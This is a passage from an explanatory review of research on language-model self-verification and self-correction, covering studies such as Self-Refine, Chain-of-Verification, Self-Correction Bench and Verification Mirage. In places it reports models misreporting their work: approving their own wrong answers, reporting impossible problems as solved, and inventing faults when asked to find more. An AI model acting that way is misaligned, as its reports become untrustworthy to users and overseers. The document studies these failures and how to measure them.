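| Recognise it only | 50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Both | 950 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 931 | 5 | 99% |

When a model can neither produce the right answer nor recognise it, the check discards half of the wrong answers at random and keeps the other half. The system needs outside evidence, and should abstain if it has none.

Once the model can recognise the cure, Hoibalbali, the check raises the share of right answers from 5% to 32%, but most accepted answers are still false. Retrying until an answer passes leaves the share at 32%. Collecting many candidates and picking the one the checker rates highest works better, provided Hoibalbali is among them. If the model produces it in 5% of tries, 60 tries will include it 95% of the time. If the model produces it once in 10,000 tries, even 1,000 tries will include it less than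 10% of the time.

When a model can recognise a correct answer but not produce it, it helps most to supply candidates from elsewhere, such as a list of known drugs for the model to judge. If the model has to write the list itself, it again has to produce the answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that models have trouble listing every acceptable answer to a question, even though judging a single answer is typically easier than producing one.

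Checking adds little when the model can both produce and recognise the right answer. It removes 45 of the 50 wrong answers but also 19 right ones. If researchers later discover a better cure and the model learns of it, the model may accept both the old drug and the new one. Its own answers will rarely name the old drug, so this error will matter mainly when the answer being checked comes from a user or an old document.

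### Why self-checking gains so little on trivia

Song and colleagues tested Qwen 2 models on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found almost no gap between the models' ability to produce correct answers and their ability to verify them. The largest model answered 41% correctly. Keeping only the answers each model rated highly raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers suspect that a model can produce or verify a fact only if the fact appeared in its training data.

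Davidson and colleagues reply that models may have seen these facts so often that they can produce them as well as they can recognise them. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the best model got most of the questions wrong. But a model also has no gap between the two abilities on facts it doesn't know at all, so a test made up mostly of well-known and unknown facts would produce this result.

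*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for another reason, that models often don't propose the answer they could recognise. The researchers asked three small open models about 1,700 questions on facts such as people's spouses and books' authors, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They trained a probe to rate the answers using the model's activations. Choosing the top-rated answer raised average accuracy only from 21% to 24%. When the researchers added the right answer to the lists that lacked it, accuracy rose to 32%. For about 9% of the questions, the probe rated the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

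One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never produced "Volvo Buses", which the probe rated highest. When asked to judge the candidates, the model gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same 98% chance of being correct. The probe had learned from labelled examples to use information in the activations that the model's verdict did not reflect, so a system that only asks the model for a verdict would miss that information.

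These failures violate two of the three conditions that Song and colleagues set for self-improvement. The generator's answers must vary enough to include better ones, and the checker must rate better answers higher. The third condition is that training a model on the answers it accepts must preserve the improvement. In their mathematics tests, the gap also grew with a stronger checker and shrank with a stronger generator, whose mistakes were harder to spot.

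### When judging is the harder task

Recognising a false statement can be difficult even when the judge did not write it. For *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026), researchers took well-rated answers from a science forum on Reddit and had a model introduce one error into each, by reversing a claim or replacing a term, such as "DNA" with "RNA". Human annotators kept 1,001 altered answers that were plausible but false. Nine models, all now old, then judged answers one at a time. Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 71%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o, the best known of them, scored 67%.

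Showing a model the original next to the altered version should make the task easier, because the model only has to pick the worse of the two. GPT-4o's verdicts on single answers correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9. From that, signal detection theory predicts that it would choose correctly between two answers about 73% of the time, but it was correct only 60% of the time. Accuracy also fell for five other models, including Llama 3.3 70B, from 67% to 50%. It rose for three, most clearly for Gemma 3 12B, from 65% to 71%.

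Wang and colleagues suspect that models rely on superficial signs when both answers sound plausible. Response bias may also contribute. GPT-4o's average precision and recall are consistent with a judge that labels the answer in the same position as false almost nine times in ten, whichever answer is actually false, though this is only an inference from the published averages.

A model can also reach a correct verdict without finding the mistake. GPT-4o located the replaced term in 47% of cases. When the researchers marked the term, the model supplied the original in 28% of cases. About 61% of the passages that the open models wrongly marked were unrelated to the error.

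*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to produce good text more readily than to understand it. After writing a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, GPT-4 wrote that the story mentioned only one design. In 10 of 13 language tasks, at least one of two GPT models was better than people at writing answers but worse than people at choosing between them. Because these results compare models with people, they don't show that a model is worse at judging answers than at writing them.

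GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were off the subject, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. A model writing a summary can choose any of many good ones and avoid whatever it finds difficult, but a model judging summaries has to deal with mistakes it didn't choose. This may be why production tends to look strongest in summaries, dialogue and other open-ended writing.

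Models are often about as good at producing short factual answers as they are at recognising correct ones. In 54 of 56 experiments in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024), which included trivia questions, models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing one, although the strongest had a small advantage. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 answers a question correctly and then marks the same answer wrong.

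Models are better at judging mathematics than producing it, at least when they judge single steps. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very hard problems, and the share of steps they judged accurately was larger than the share they had written correctly. A checker that accepted every step would only have matched the share written correctly.

Models can do much worse when they judge whole solutions. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gave models worked solutions with an invented supporting fact or a missing step. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29% of the solutions with an invented fact and 5% of those with a missing step. This goes against the prediction from phonemic restoration that gaps should be easier to notice than invented content. But a reader could often infer the missing step, and the judge only had to say whether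 the answer followed.

A model can also be good at solving problems and poor at noticing that one has no solution. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) tested models on 25 sound problems and 30 versions with a flaw that made them impossible. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the sound problems but rejected only 7 of the flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. Across all the models, those that solved more sound problems also tended to reject more flawed ones, but the solving scores alone would not have revealed how much these two differed in rejecting flawed problems.

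## Checking a draft in the same context or in a fresh one

A model can state a falsehood that it would reject if asked about it separately. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions that the models often got wrong, making further false claims to justify their answers. In a separate check, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

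A language model predicts each word from all the text before it. A checker in the same conversation therefore has the question, the draft and the arguments for the draft as input, and approval is a natural continuation of that text. The context may make the error harder to detect, much as Samuel's listeners judged a speech sound less well inside a word than alone.

### How a visible answer influences the next one

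Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how strongly a model's first answer influences its second. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes belongs to a city, and then let it answer again. In some conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". The experiment wouldn't work on people because they would remember their first answer.

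When Gemma received no new information, it never changed an answer it could see, and it became about 21 percentage points too confident. With the answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. When the prompt reported that another model had chosen the other option, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible.

The researchers gave Gemma an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and replaced its visible answer with a wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer about three quarters of the time, so it was not simply copying.

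Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the first answer is right = 80/20 × 30/70 ≈ 1.7

The first answer still has a 63% chance of being right, so Gemma should keep it. In the experiment, when its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched unless it had been more than about 96% sure of that answer.

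When a model is asked to review a draft, seeing the draft may therefore lead it to approve an error, and a hint that something is wrong may lead it to abandon a correct answer.

### Self-Refine and the first doubts

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned critique and revision into a loop. The same model, M, writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds:

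criticismₜ = M(request, draftₜ)

draftₜ₊₁ = M(request, draft₀, criticism₀, …, draftₜ, criticismₜ)

In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one by one. It then criticized the program as slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the revised program used.

The loop worked well on tasks with many acceptable answers. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won about 75% of comparisons with its first ones, although the judges included GPT-4 itself as well as people. The share of programs GPT-4 sped up rose from 27% to 36%. On school mathematics, however, its accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT checked its own mathematics, it said "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. If both figures cover the same problems, ChatGPT approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers.

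Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested revision on questions with definite answers. A model answered each question, reviewed its answer, and then used the review to answer again. It was not told whether its answers were right. The table shows the percentage of right answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

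| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions from each test, so GPT-4's loss on CommonSenseQA amounts to a few answers. The drops of 20 points or more are too large to be due to chance. After one review, Llama 2 scored between 43.5% and 58% in mathematics, depending on how the review prompt was worded, but no prompt raised it above its score before the review.

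Some earlier studies had reported gains because they stopped the loop as soon as an answer was right, which requires the answer key. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% this way. The test offers five options, so a model told that its answer is wrong can find the right one half the time by making up to two different guesses among the other four. Guessing alone would have raised the score to about 88%, which accounts for most of the gain.

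Without the answer key, revision can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones. If a model is right with probability p, spoils a share b of its right answers and repairs a share c of its wrong ones, then

accuracy after revision = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

Accuracy after checking is higher than the initial accuracy p only if c/b is greater than p/(1 − p), where c is the fraction of wrong answers the model corrects and b is the fraction of right answers it makes wrong. To improve, a model that starts at 95% accuracy has to correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

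Results from *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, fit this formula. Across five models without reasoning training, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had confabulated a fault while checking. Accuracy fell more on easy questions than on hard ones because more of the easy answers were right to begin with and could be made wrong.

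Part of Self-Refine's success also came from its instructions. One of its tasks was to write a sentence using all the words in a long list, and the review prompt explained this task better than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the explanation into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found that many positive reports of self-correction relied on an answer key or a weak first prompt. It found no convincing evidence that a model could correct its own answers on general tasks through prompting alone. Models could revise well when given reliable criticism, but they could not reliably produce that criticism themselves.

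According to the survey, self-correction worked in three situations: when the response split into parts that are easy to check, when the task allowed reliable outside evidence, and when developers had trained the model on a large set of criticisms and revisions, often more than 100,000.

### What reasoning models changed

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and often correct themselves as they do. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares them with ordinary models across seven model families. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' responses, compared with 3% to 15% for the others. Signs of well-calibrated confidence were about equally common in both groups, so when a model corrects itself more often, its confidence isn't necessarily a better guide to whether its answer is right.

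Huang and colleagues instead asked the model to review an answer it had already given. Prompts for this kind of review have improved too. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports consistent gains on five reasoning tests from having the model work out an abstract version of the task before revising. With older prompts, small models still often turned right answers into wrong ones.

A reasoning model can still judge its own work differently in the same context than in a fresh one. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 repair faults in real software and rate its own repairs, then ran the software's tests to see which repairs worked. In a new context, GPT-5 rated a working repair higher than a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the repair in its next turn in the same conversation, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. In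 the same conversation, GPT-5 erred mainly by rating faulty repairs too highly.

Claude Sonnet 4's figure for GPT-5's repairs stayed at 99% even when the researchers presented the code as Claude's own earlier output, so the bias seems to occur only when the model really wrote the code. In related tests, simply telling the model it was the author made little difference, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

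A model may still accept a good correction to its own draft. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as one to write in capitals. A program selected a fix that worked. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the fix in its original conversation, and a different model did the same in a fresh one. The models that wrote the drafts resisted the fixes little or no more than the other models did. The comparison changes the model as well as the context, but it suggests that models have more trouble finding mistakes in their own drafts than accepting corrections to them.

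### Chain-of-Verification

If the draft misleads the checker, the checker can gather its evidence without looking at the draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built such a method, in which one model carries out four steps from memory:

1. It writes a draft. When a user asks for politicians born in New York City, it lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
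2. It reads the draft and plans questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers them: Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It revises the list, keeping Trump and removing the other two.

The model may have listed Clinton and Bloomberg because Clinton was a senator for New York and Bloomberg was the city's mayor. A question about a birthplace asks for the relevant fact directly. It also names the person and asks for the place, and Calderon and colleagues found that models recall some facts in one direction but not the other.

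The researchers compared three ways to carry out the third step. In the joint version, the model plans and answers the questions in a single prompt that includes the draft. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers.

They tested the method on 56 requests for lists like the one above, using Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The table gives approximate totals, calculated from the published averages.

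| Version | Right names | Wrong names | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without checking | 33 | 165 | 17% |
| Joint | 23 | 55 | 29% |
| Two-step | 21 | 38 | 36% |
| Factored | 21 | 44 | 32% |

Every version removed most of the wrong names and about a third of the right ones. Hiding the draft removed another 11 to 17 wrong names and about two right ones. These numbers are small. Separate prompts did slightly worse here than a single prompt for all the questions. On a harder set of lists, the share of right names was 12% in the draft, 15% in the joint version, 21% in the two-step version and 22% in the factored version.

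Llama answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, and 17% of the names in its drafts were right, but these figures measure different tasks. A check can succeed even when its answer is wrong. If the model answers that Clinton was born in Boston, it will still correctly remove her from the list. A wrong birthplace can also lead it to remove someone who belongs on the list.

In biographies, 56% of the facts in the drafts were correct, compared with 61% in the joint version and 64% in the factored version. The share rose to 71% when the model also compared each separate answer with the draft and noted whether they agreed. On average, a biography then contained about 3.5 wrong facts, down from 7.3 in the draft, and only about half a correct fact fewer. The model sees the draft during this comparison, but only after it has answered the questions independently.

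The form of the question also matters. A yes-or-no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the draft's claim, and Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether or not they were true. On the harder lists, 19% of the factored version's names were correct with yes-or-no questions, compared with 22% with open ones.

Kamoi and colleagues treat Chain-of-Verification as an exception to their negative finding, because a list can be split into separate claims, and checking each claim is easier than producing them all together. The method can't supply facts the model lacks. On very rare subjects, a system that could search the web wrote more accurate biographies than Chain-of-Verification did.

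### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model's reaction to an error depends on who appears to have made it. In one item, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and the error is the sentence "The answer is 3." This sentence appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The text is otherwise the same, and the model is not asked to check the answer.

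Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% of the time when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%. The blind spot is therefore the relative drop in accuracy between the two cases, not the share of errors the model misses.

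The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on errors ranging from trivial sums to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. The models could correct many of the same errors when they appeared in the user's message, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 12% of cases without the word and 87% with it. With reasoning on, it reached 84%. But every item in these datasets contains an error, so the results don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The experiments by Huang and colleagues are a reason to measure this risk too.

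Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used in training. Most ordinary training examples contain no words such as "Wait" or "However" that can introduce a correction, because people prefer polished answers. In two of the three datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved on mathematics even though almost none of the examples were mathematical, so it had probably learned a habit of correction rather than new facts.

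Tsui also looked inside two small models and found a consistent difference between their activations for errors in the model's reply and errors in the user's message:

d = average(h_reply − h_user)

Here h is the list of activations at the last token of the error. Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processed an error in its own reply made a correction more likely, but a random change of the same size generally did not. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along d, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

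The blind spot seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that Claude rated another model's code accurately even when it appeared to be Claude's own, but the two studies used different tasks. Tsui measured whether a model starts to correct an error without being asked, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating. A model may judge an error well when asked but never stop to judge it otherwise.

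Planted errors also make the problem look easier to fix than it is. Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to catch at least that share. For the rest, they may have lacked the knowledge or failed to use it both in their own output and in the user's message.

### A mathematical account and its assumptions

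Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state, hₜ, and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes T more tokens. The combined effect of all the steps is

F = J₁J₂…J_T, where Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, a disturbance eventually fades when F acts on it repeatedly. By their main theorem, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

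The theorem assumes that each state equals the previous one plus a smooth update, that every step has a limited effect, and that F has a single largest eigenvalue. The first assumption doesn't hold for transformers, the kind of network behind these models. A transformer adds updates from layer to layer while it processes one token, but the next token starts from its own initial state and uses information from earlier tokens through attention.

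The proof also treats an outside error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance in its state. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are fixed text and differ only in the marker for the speaker.

A further theorem is meant to explain the effect of "Wait". It predicts that a word triggers a correction if the relative size of the disturbance it causes is greater than

(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in that range, which is exactly where the blind spot occurs under their main theorem. Their calculation for "Wait" uses a ρ of 0.95, at which the model should have no blind spot to remove.

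They report ρ above 1 for two ordinary models with blind spots over 60%, and below 1 for two reasoning models with blind spots under 10%. Tsui's explanation based on training data predicts the same split, so these measurements don't favour the spectral account over it.

### Cross-Context Review

Users can also start a new session and paste in only the finished text. *Cross-Context Review* (Tae-Eun Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, such as crediting an invention to the wrong company in a script. Claude reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions.

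The table shows the share of reported errors that matched a planted one (precision) and the share of planted errors that the reviewer found (recall). F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished text only, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The whole original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
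| The text and the original request, in a fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The whole original session and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004). It was not significantly better than a single review in the original session (p = 0.26), and the single review found slightly more of the planted errors. All four conditions missed over 70% of the planted errors. Precision may be somewhat higher than measured, because the scoring counted real but unplanted errors as false alarms.

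The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that the fresh review came first in all three runs, but Song later found that it had done so in only one. Song also excluded one run of the single review in the original session, because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and nobody could confirm that Claude had produced them. If that run had been included, the fresh review's advantage over the single review would have been significant.

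Language also complicates the comparison. Claude reviewed the Korean texts in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh ones. Claude may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared its findings with Korean descriptions and may have missed some matches when the findings were in English.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a related experiment on repeated reviews, in which a second round raised the number of false alarms by 62% and made the results worse overall. Asking a model to find more errors may lead it to report more, whether or not they exist.

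### What a fresh context can't remove

A fresh context removes the model's earlier answer and the arguments for it, which also removes the bias toward that answer that Kumaran and colleagues measured. It can also remove information the checker needs. A reviewer who sees only a finished program can't tell whether it does what the user asked, although Song's reviewers did no better when they could see the request.

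A fresh session still runs the same model, with the same learned knowledge and tendencies. Song used fresh sessions to check the paper itself. The first found 15 errors, including contradictions between the abstract and the tables, but missed that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names, because the model still tended to accept plausible citations. A later session found these errors because it had a more specific instruction to concentrate on the references.

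In the earlier example, the generator is right 70% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers but always passes 40% of wrong ones. If the checker also accepts half of the remaining wrong answers in the original conversation, 75% of the answers it accepts are right. If it accepts only a tenth of them in a fresh context, the share rises to 82%, close to the 84% it would reach if the checker rejected them all.

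Hiding the entire draft doesn't remove these shared errors either, since a model often repeats its mistake when it answers the question again without seeing its first answer.

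## When the generator and the checker make the same mistakes

Suppose a model has learned from incorrect training text that a drug is safe in pregnancy. The model will recommend the drug in one session and approve the recommendation in a new one. This is a shared error, a mistake that the generator makes and the checker accepts for the same reason.

A checker that accepts many wrong answers does not necessarily share the generator's errors. It may be lenient and accept almost anything. The answers may be misleading, as when a harmless shadow on an X-ray looks like a tumour to everyone who sees it. Or the checker may accept its own errors more readily than equally convincing errors by other models. The remedy depends on the cause. A stricter passing score helps if the checker is lenient, and using a different model as the checker helps if it accepts its own errors too readily, but neither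 does much about errors that look correct to every model.

### How to separate the causes

Researchers can separate the causes with a crossed design, in which they collect wrong answers from several models and have every model judge all of them. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each checker accepts, using hypothetical results for three models.

| Checker | X's wrong answers | Y's wrong answers | Z's wrong answers |
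|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Model Y | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Model Z | 50% | 50% | 94% |

Model Y is a more lenient checker than Model Z, since Y accepts 80% of Model X's errors and Z accepts only 50%. Z's errors are harder to detect than Y's, since X accepts 80% of Z's errors but only 50% of Y's. X is also biased towards its own errors, since it accepts 80% of them while Z accepts 50%, even though X and Z accept Y's errors at the same rate.

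Researchers measure this preference by comparing odds. X accepts its own errors at odds of 4 to 1, and Z accepts the same errors at 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 4. Z favours its own errors just as strongly, although this is harder to see from the percentages. Judging by X's verdicts, an equally strict checker would accept 80% of Z's errors, or odds of 4 to 1. Z accepts 94%, or odds of 16 to 1, so the odds ratio is again 4.

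If each model had checked only its own answers, the results would have been 80%, 94% and 94%. These figures would not have shown that Y is lenient or that Z makes deceptive errors.

### Six models judge one another's errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, used a crossed design with six small open models that take images and text as input. The models answered questions about images from five medical collections, such as which organ a scan shows or how many lesions it contains. Each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh context, and judged whether the answer was correct. A separate language model marked the answers against reference answers, and a human expert agreed with 98 of 100 of its marks.

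On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The published averages imply that they accepted about 81% of their right ones. Their d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was therefore only about 0.3, where 0 is chance.

Leniency explains part of this. After accepting one answer to a question, Phi-4, a Microsoft model, also accepted a competing answer in 187 of 255 cases. When one answer was "yes" and the other "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

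For the crossed test, all six models judged all 20,394 wrong answers without being told who had written them, which gave 122,364 verdicts. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of the form

log odds of acceptance = checker + generator + dataset + own + question

The checker term measures how lenient the checker is, the generator term measures how convincing the generator's errors are, and the question term accounts for questions where wrong answers pass easily. The "own" term applies only when a checker judges its own answer, and e raised to that term is the odds ratio.

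| Model | Own wrong answers accepted | Odds ratio for own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.17 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.32 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.53 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.38 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.36 |

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models. A checker that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 90% at 8.53. HuatuoGPT-Vision was the most lenient model, but another model had a stronger bias toward its own errors.

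### Do models prefer their own answers in general?

Several studies had found that language models used as judges favour their own text. If a model favours everything it writes, it will also favour its own errors, so Jin and colleagues repeated the test with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average across the six models, checkers accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the difference was about 10 points.

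On average, the models' preference for their own answers was about 7 points stronger when those answers were wrong (95% interval 2 to 12). This difference makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, so it is more damaging than an equal preference for both, which would mostly shift response bias. But the average depends heavily on Gemma, whose preference was 26 points stronger for wrong answers. For the other five models, the difference averages about 3 points. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main test, favoured its right and wrong answers about equally, so its result may reflect a general preference for its own answers.

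A model can favour its own answers without recognising its own style. If it checks a candidate answer by solving the problem itself and comparing results, it will accept more of its own answers than other models' answers, both right and wrong, because it tends to reach the same answer again.

### Looking at the same picture again

Hiding a model's earlier wrong answer from it seldom removed the error. When the models answered a question again without seeing that answer, they repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases on average. In a closer analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, they did so in 75.7% of cases, and only 8.3% of the new answers were right.

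The checkers might also have been ignoring the image. To test this, the researchers replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same collection, choosing one used for the same type of question where possible. The checkers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. So the image affected some verdicts, but after the swap the checkers stopped accepting right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The test can't show exactly how much the image matters, because a similar scan may contain the same finding.

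Drawing a box around the relevant part of the image did not clearly help either. It lowered acceptance by about 8 points for wrong answers and 6 for right ones. Cropping the image to that part lowered acceptance by 14 points for wrong answers and 24 for right ones. Neither result establishes that the checker's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones changed.

In a small experiment with 40 images, extra information helped models check statements only when it settled the question. Five models judged statements about whether a marked region lay to the left or right of the middle, or above or below it. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 44% when given the region's position on the irrelevant axis, and 57% when given its position on the relevant axis.

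Even 57% is poor, since the position on the relevant axis determines the answer. Some of these models' failures as checkers therefore come from a weakness in using evidence, which a larger model might not have.

### What happens when the verdicts become feedback

Jin and colleagues also fed each verdict and its explanation back to the generator over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up still wrong but accepted by the checker, and the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. A false acceptance does more harm in such a loop than in a single check, because the generator receives an explanation that supports its error.

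Shared mistakes are easy to miss because a model that agrees with itself can look dependable. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this agreement in ten models, using 491 concepts from medicine, finance and other fields. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answered the new question. In another, it produced an example with certain properties and then judged whether the example had them. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line in a football stadium, listed its properties and then answered that the line did not have all of them.

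The researchers compared these scores with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their medical exam scores. In the fitted equation, a 0.2 increase in self-agreement (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) corresponds to about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

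This is modest evidence from only ten models, and it does not show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept. The result also weakened considerably without one of the tests, in which a model could approve a correct answer that rested on an incomplete explanation. Still, designers who choose a model because its verdicts match its answers may end up with one that repeats its mistakes and approves them.

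### MirageCheck

The coordinate experiment suggests that a checker should look for what would distinguish the candidate from another answer. Jin and colleagues built MirageCheck around this idea. It rechecks only answers the model has already accepted, and every step uses the same model in a fresh context.

In an invented example, a model is asked which kidneys in a scan contain a cyst. It answers "both" and then accepts that answer.

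1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. This time it answers "only the right", which becomes the rival.
2. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image. It turns their disagreement into a neutral question: is there a round, dark area in the left kidney?
3. In the Measure step, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It records that the left kidney has an even texture.
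4. In the Bind step, the model sees that record and the two answers in random order, with nothing to show which came first. It picks the answer that the record supports, "only the right", and the system withdraws its acceptance of "both".

If the model had recorded a dark area in the left kidney, the candidate would have remained accepted. The rival determines what the model looks for but doesn't count as evidence against the candidate. The Contrast step requires an observation that should differ if the candidate is false, unlike the noise in phonemic restoration.

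The information barriers reduced false acceptances. When the researchers let the model see both answers during the Measure step, the false acceptance rate rose by 3 percentage points. Removing the Contrast step had a larger effect, raising the rate from 53% to 72% on one set of images.

Across all models and datasets, MirageCheck lowered the false acceptance rate from 71% to roughly 40% or 45%, depending on which of the paper's two sets of averages is used. MirageCheck's advantage over the best competing method was either 19.4 or 14.6 percentage points. It also rejected more correct answers, and the true acceptance rate fell from about 81% to 64% in the more conservative averages.

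The models answered about 41% of the questions correctly in the five-round experiment. At that accuracy, an ordinary check of 1,000 answers would accept about 335 right and 417 wrong ones, while MirageCheck would accept about 266 right and 263 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 45% to 50%.

MirageCheck also needs many model calls, averaging 9.17 per answer in the part of the experiment where the researchers recorded them all. To test whether the extra calls alone explained the improvement, they gave an ordinary check nine votes. Its false acceptance rate was 76%, compared with 56% for MirageCheck on the same questions. However, the nine votes used a setting that makes a model repeat itself almost exactly, which makes the comparison less demanding. A more convincing control shows that the gain came from more than added strictness. On one dataset, the researchers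 withdrew as many acceptances as MirageCheck had, but chose them at random. This made the verdicts worse overall, whereas MirageCheck improved them.

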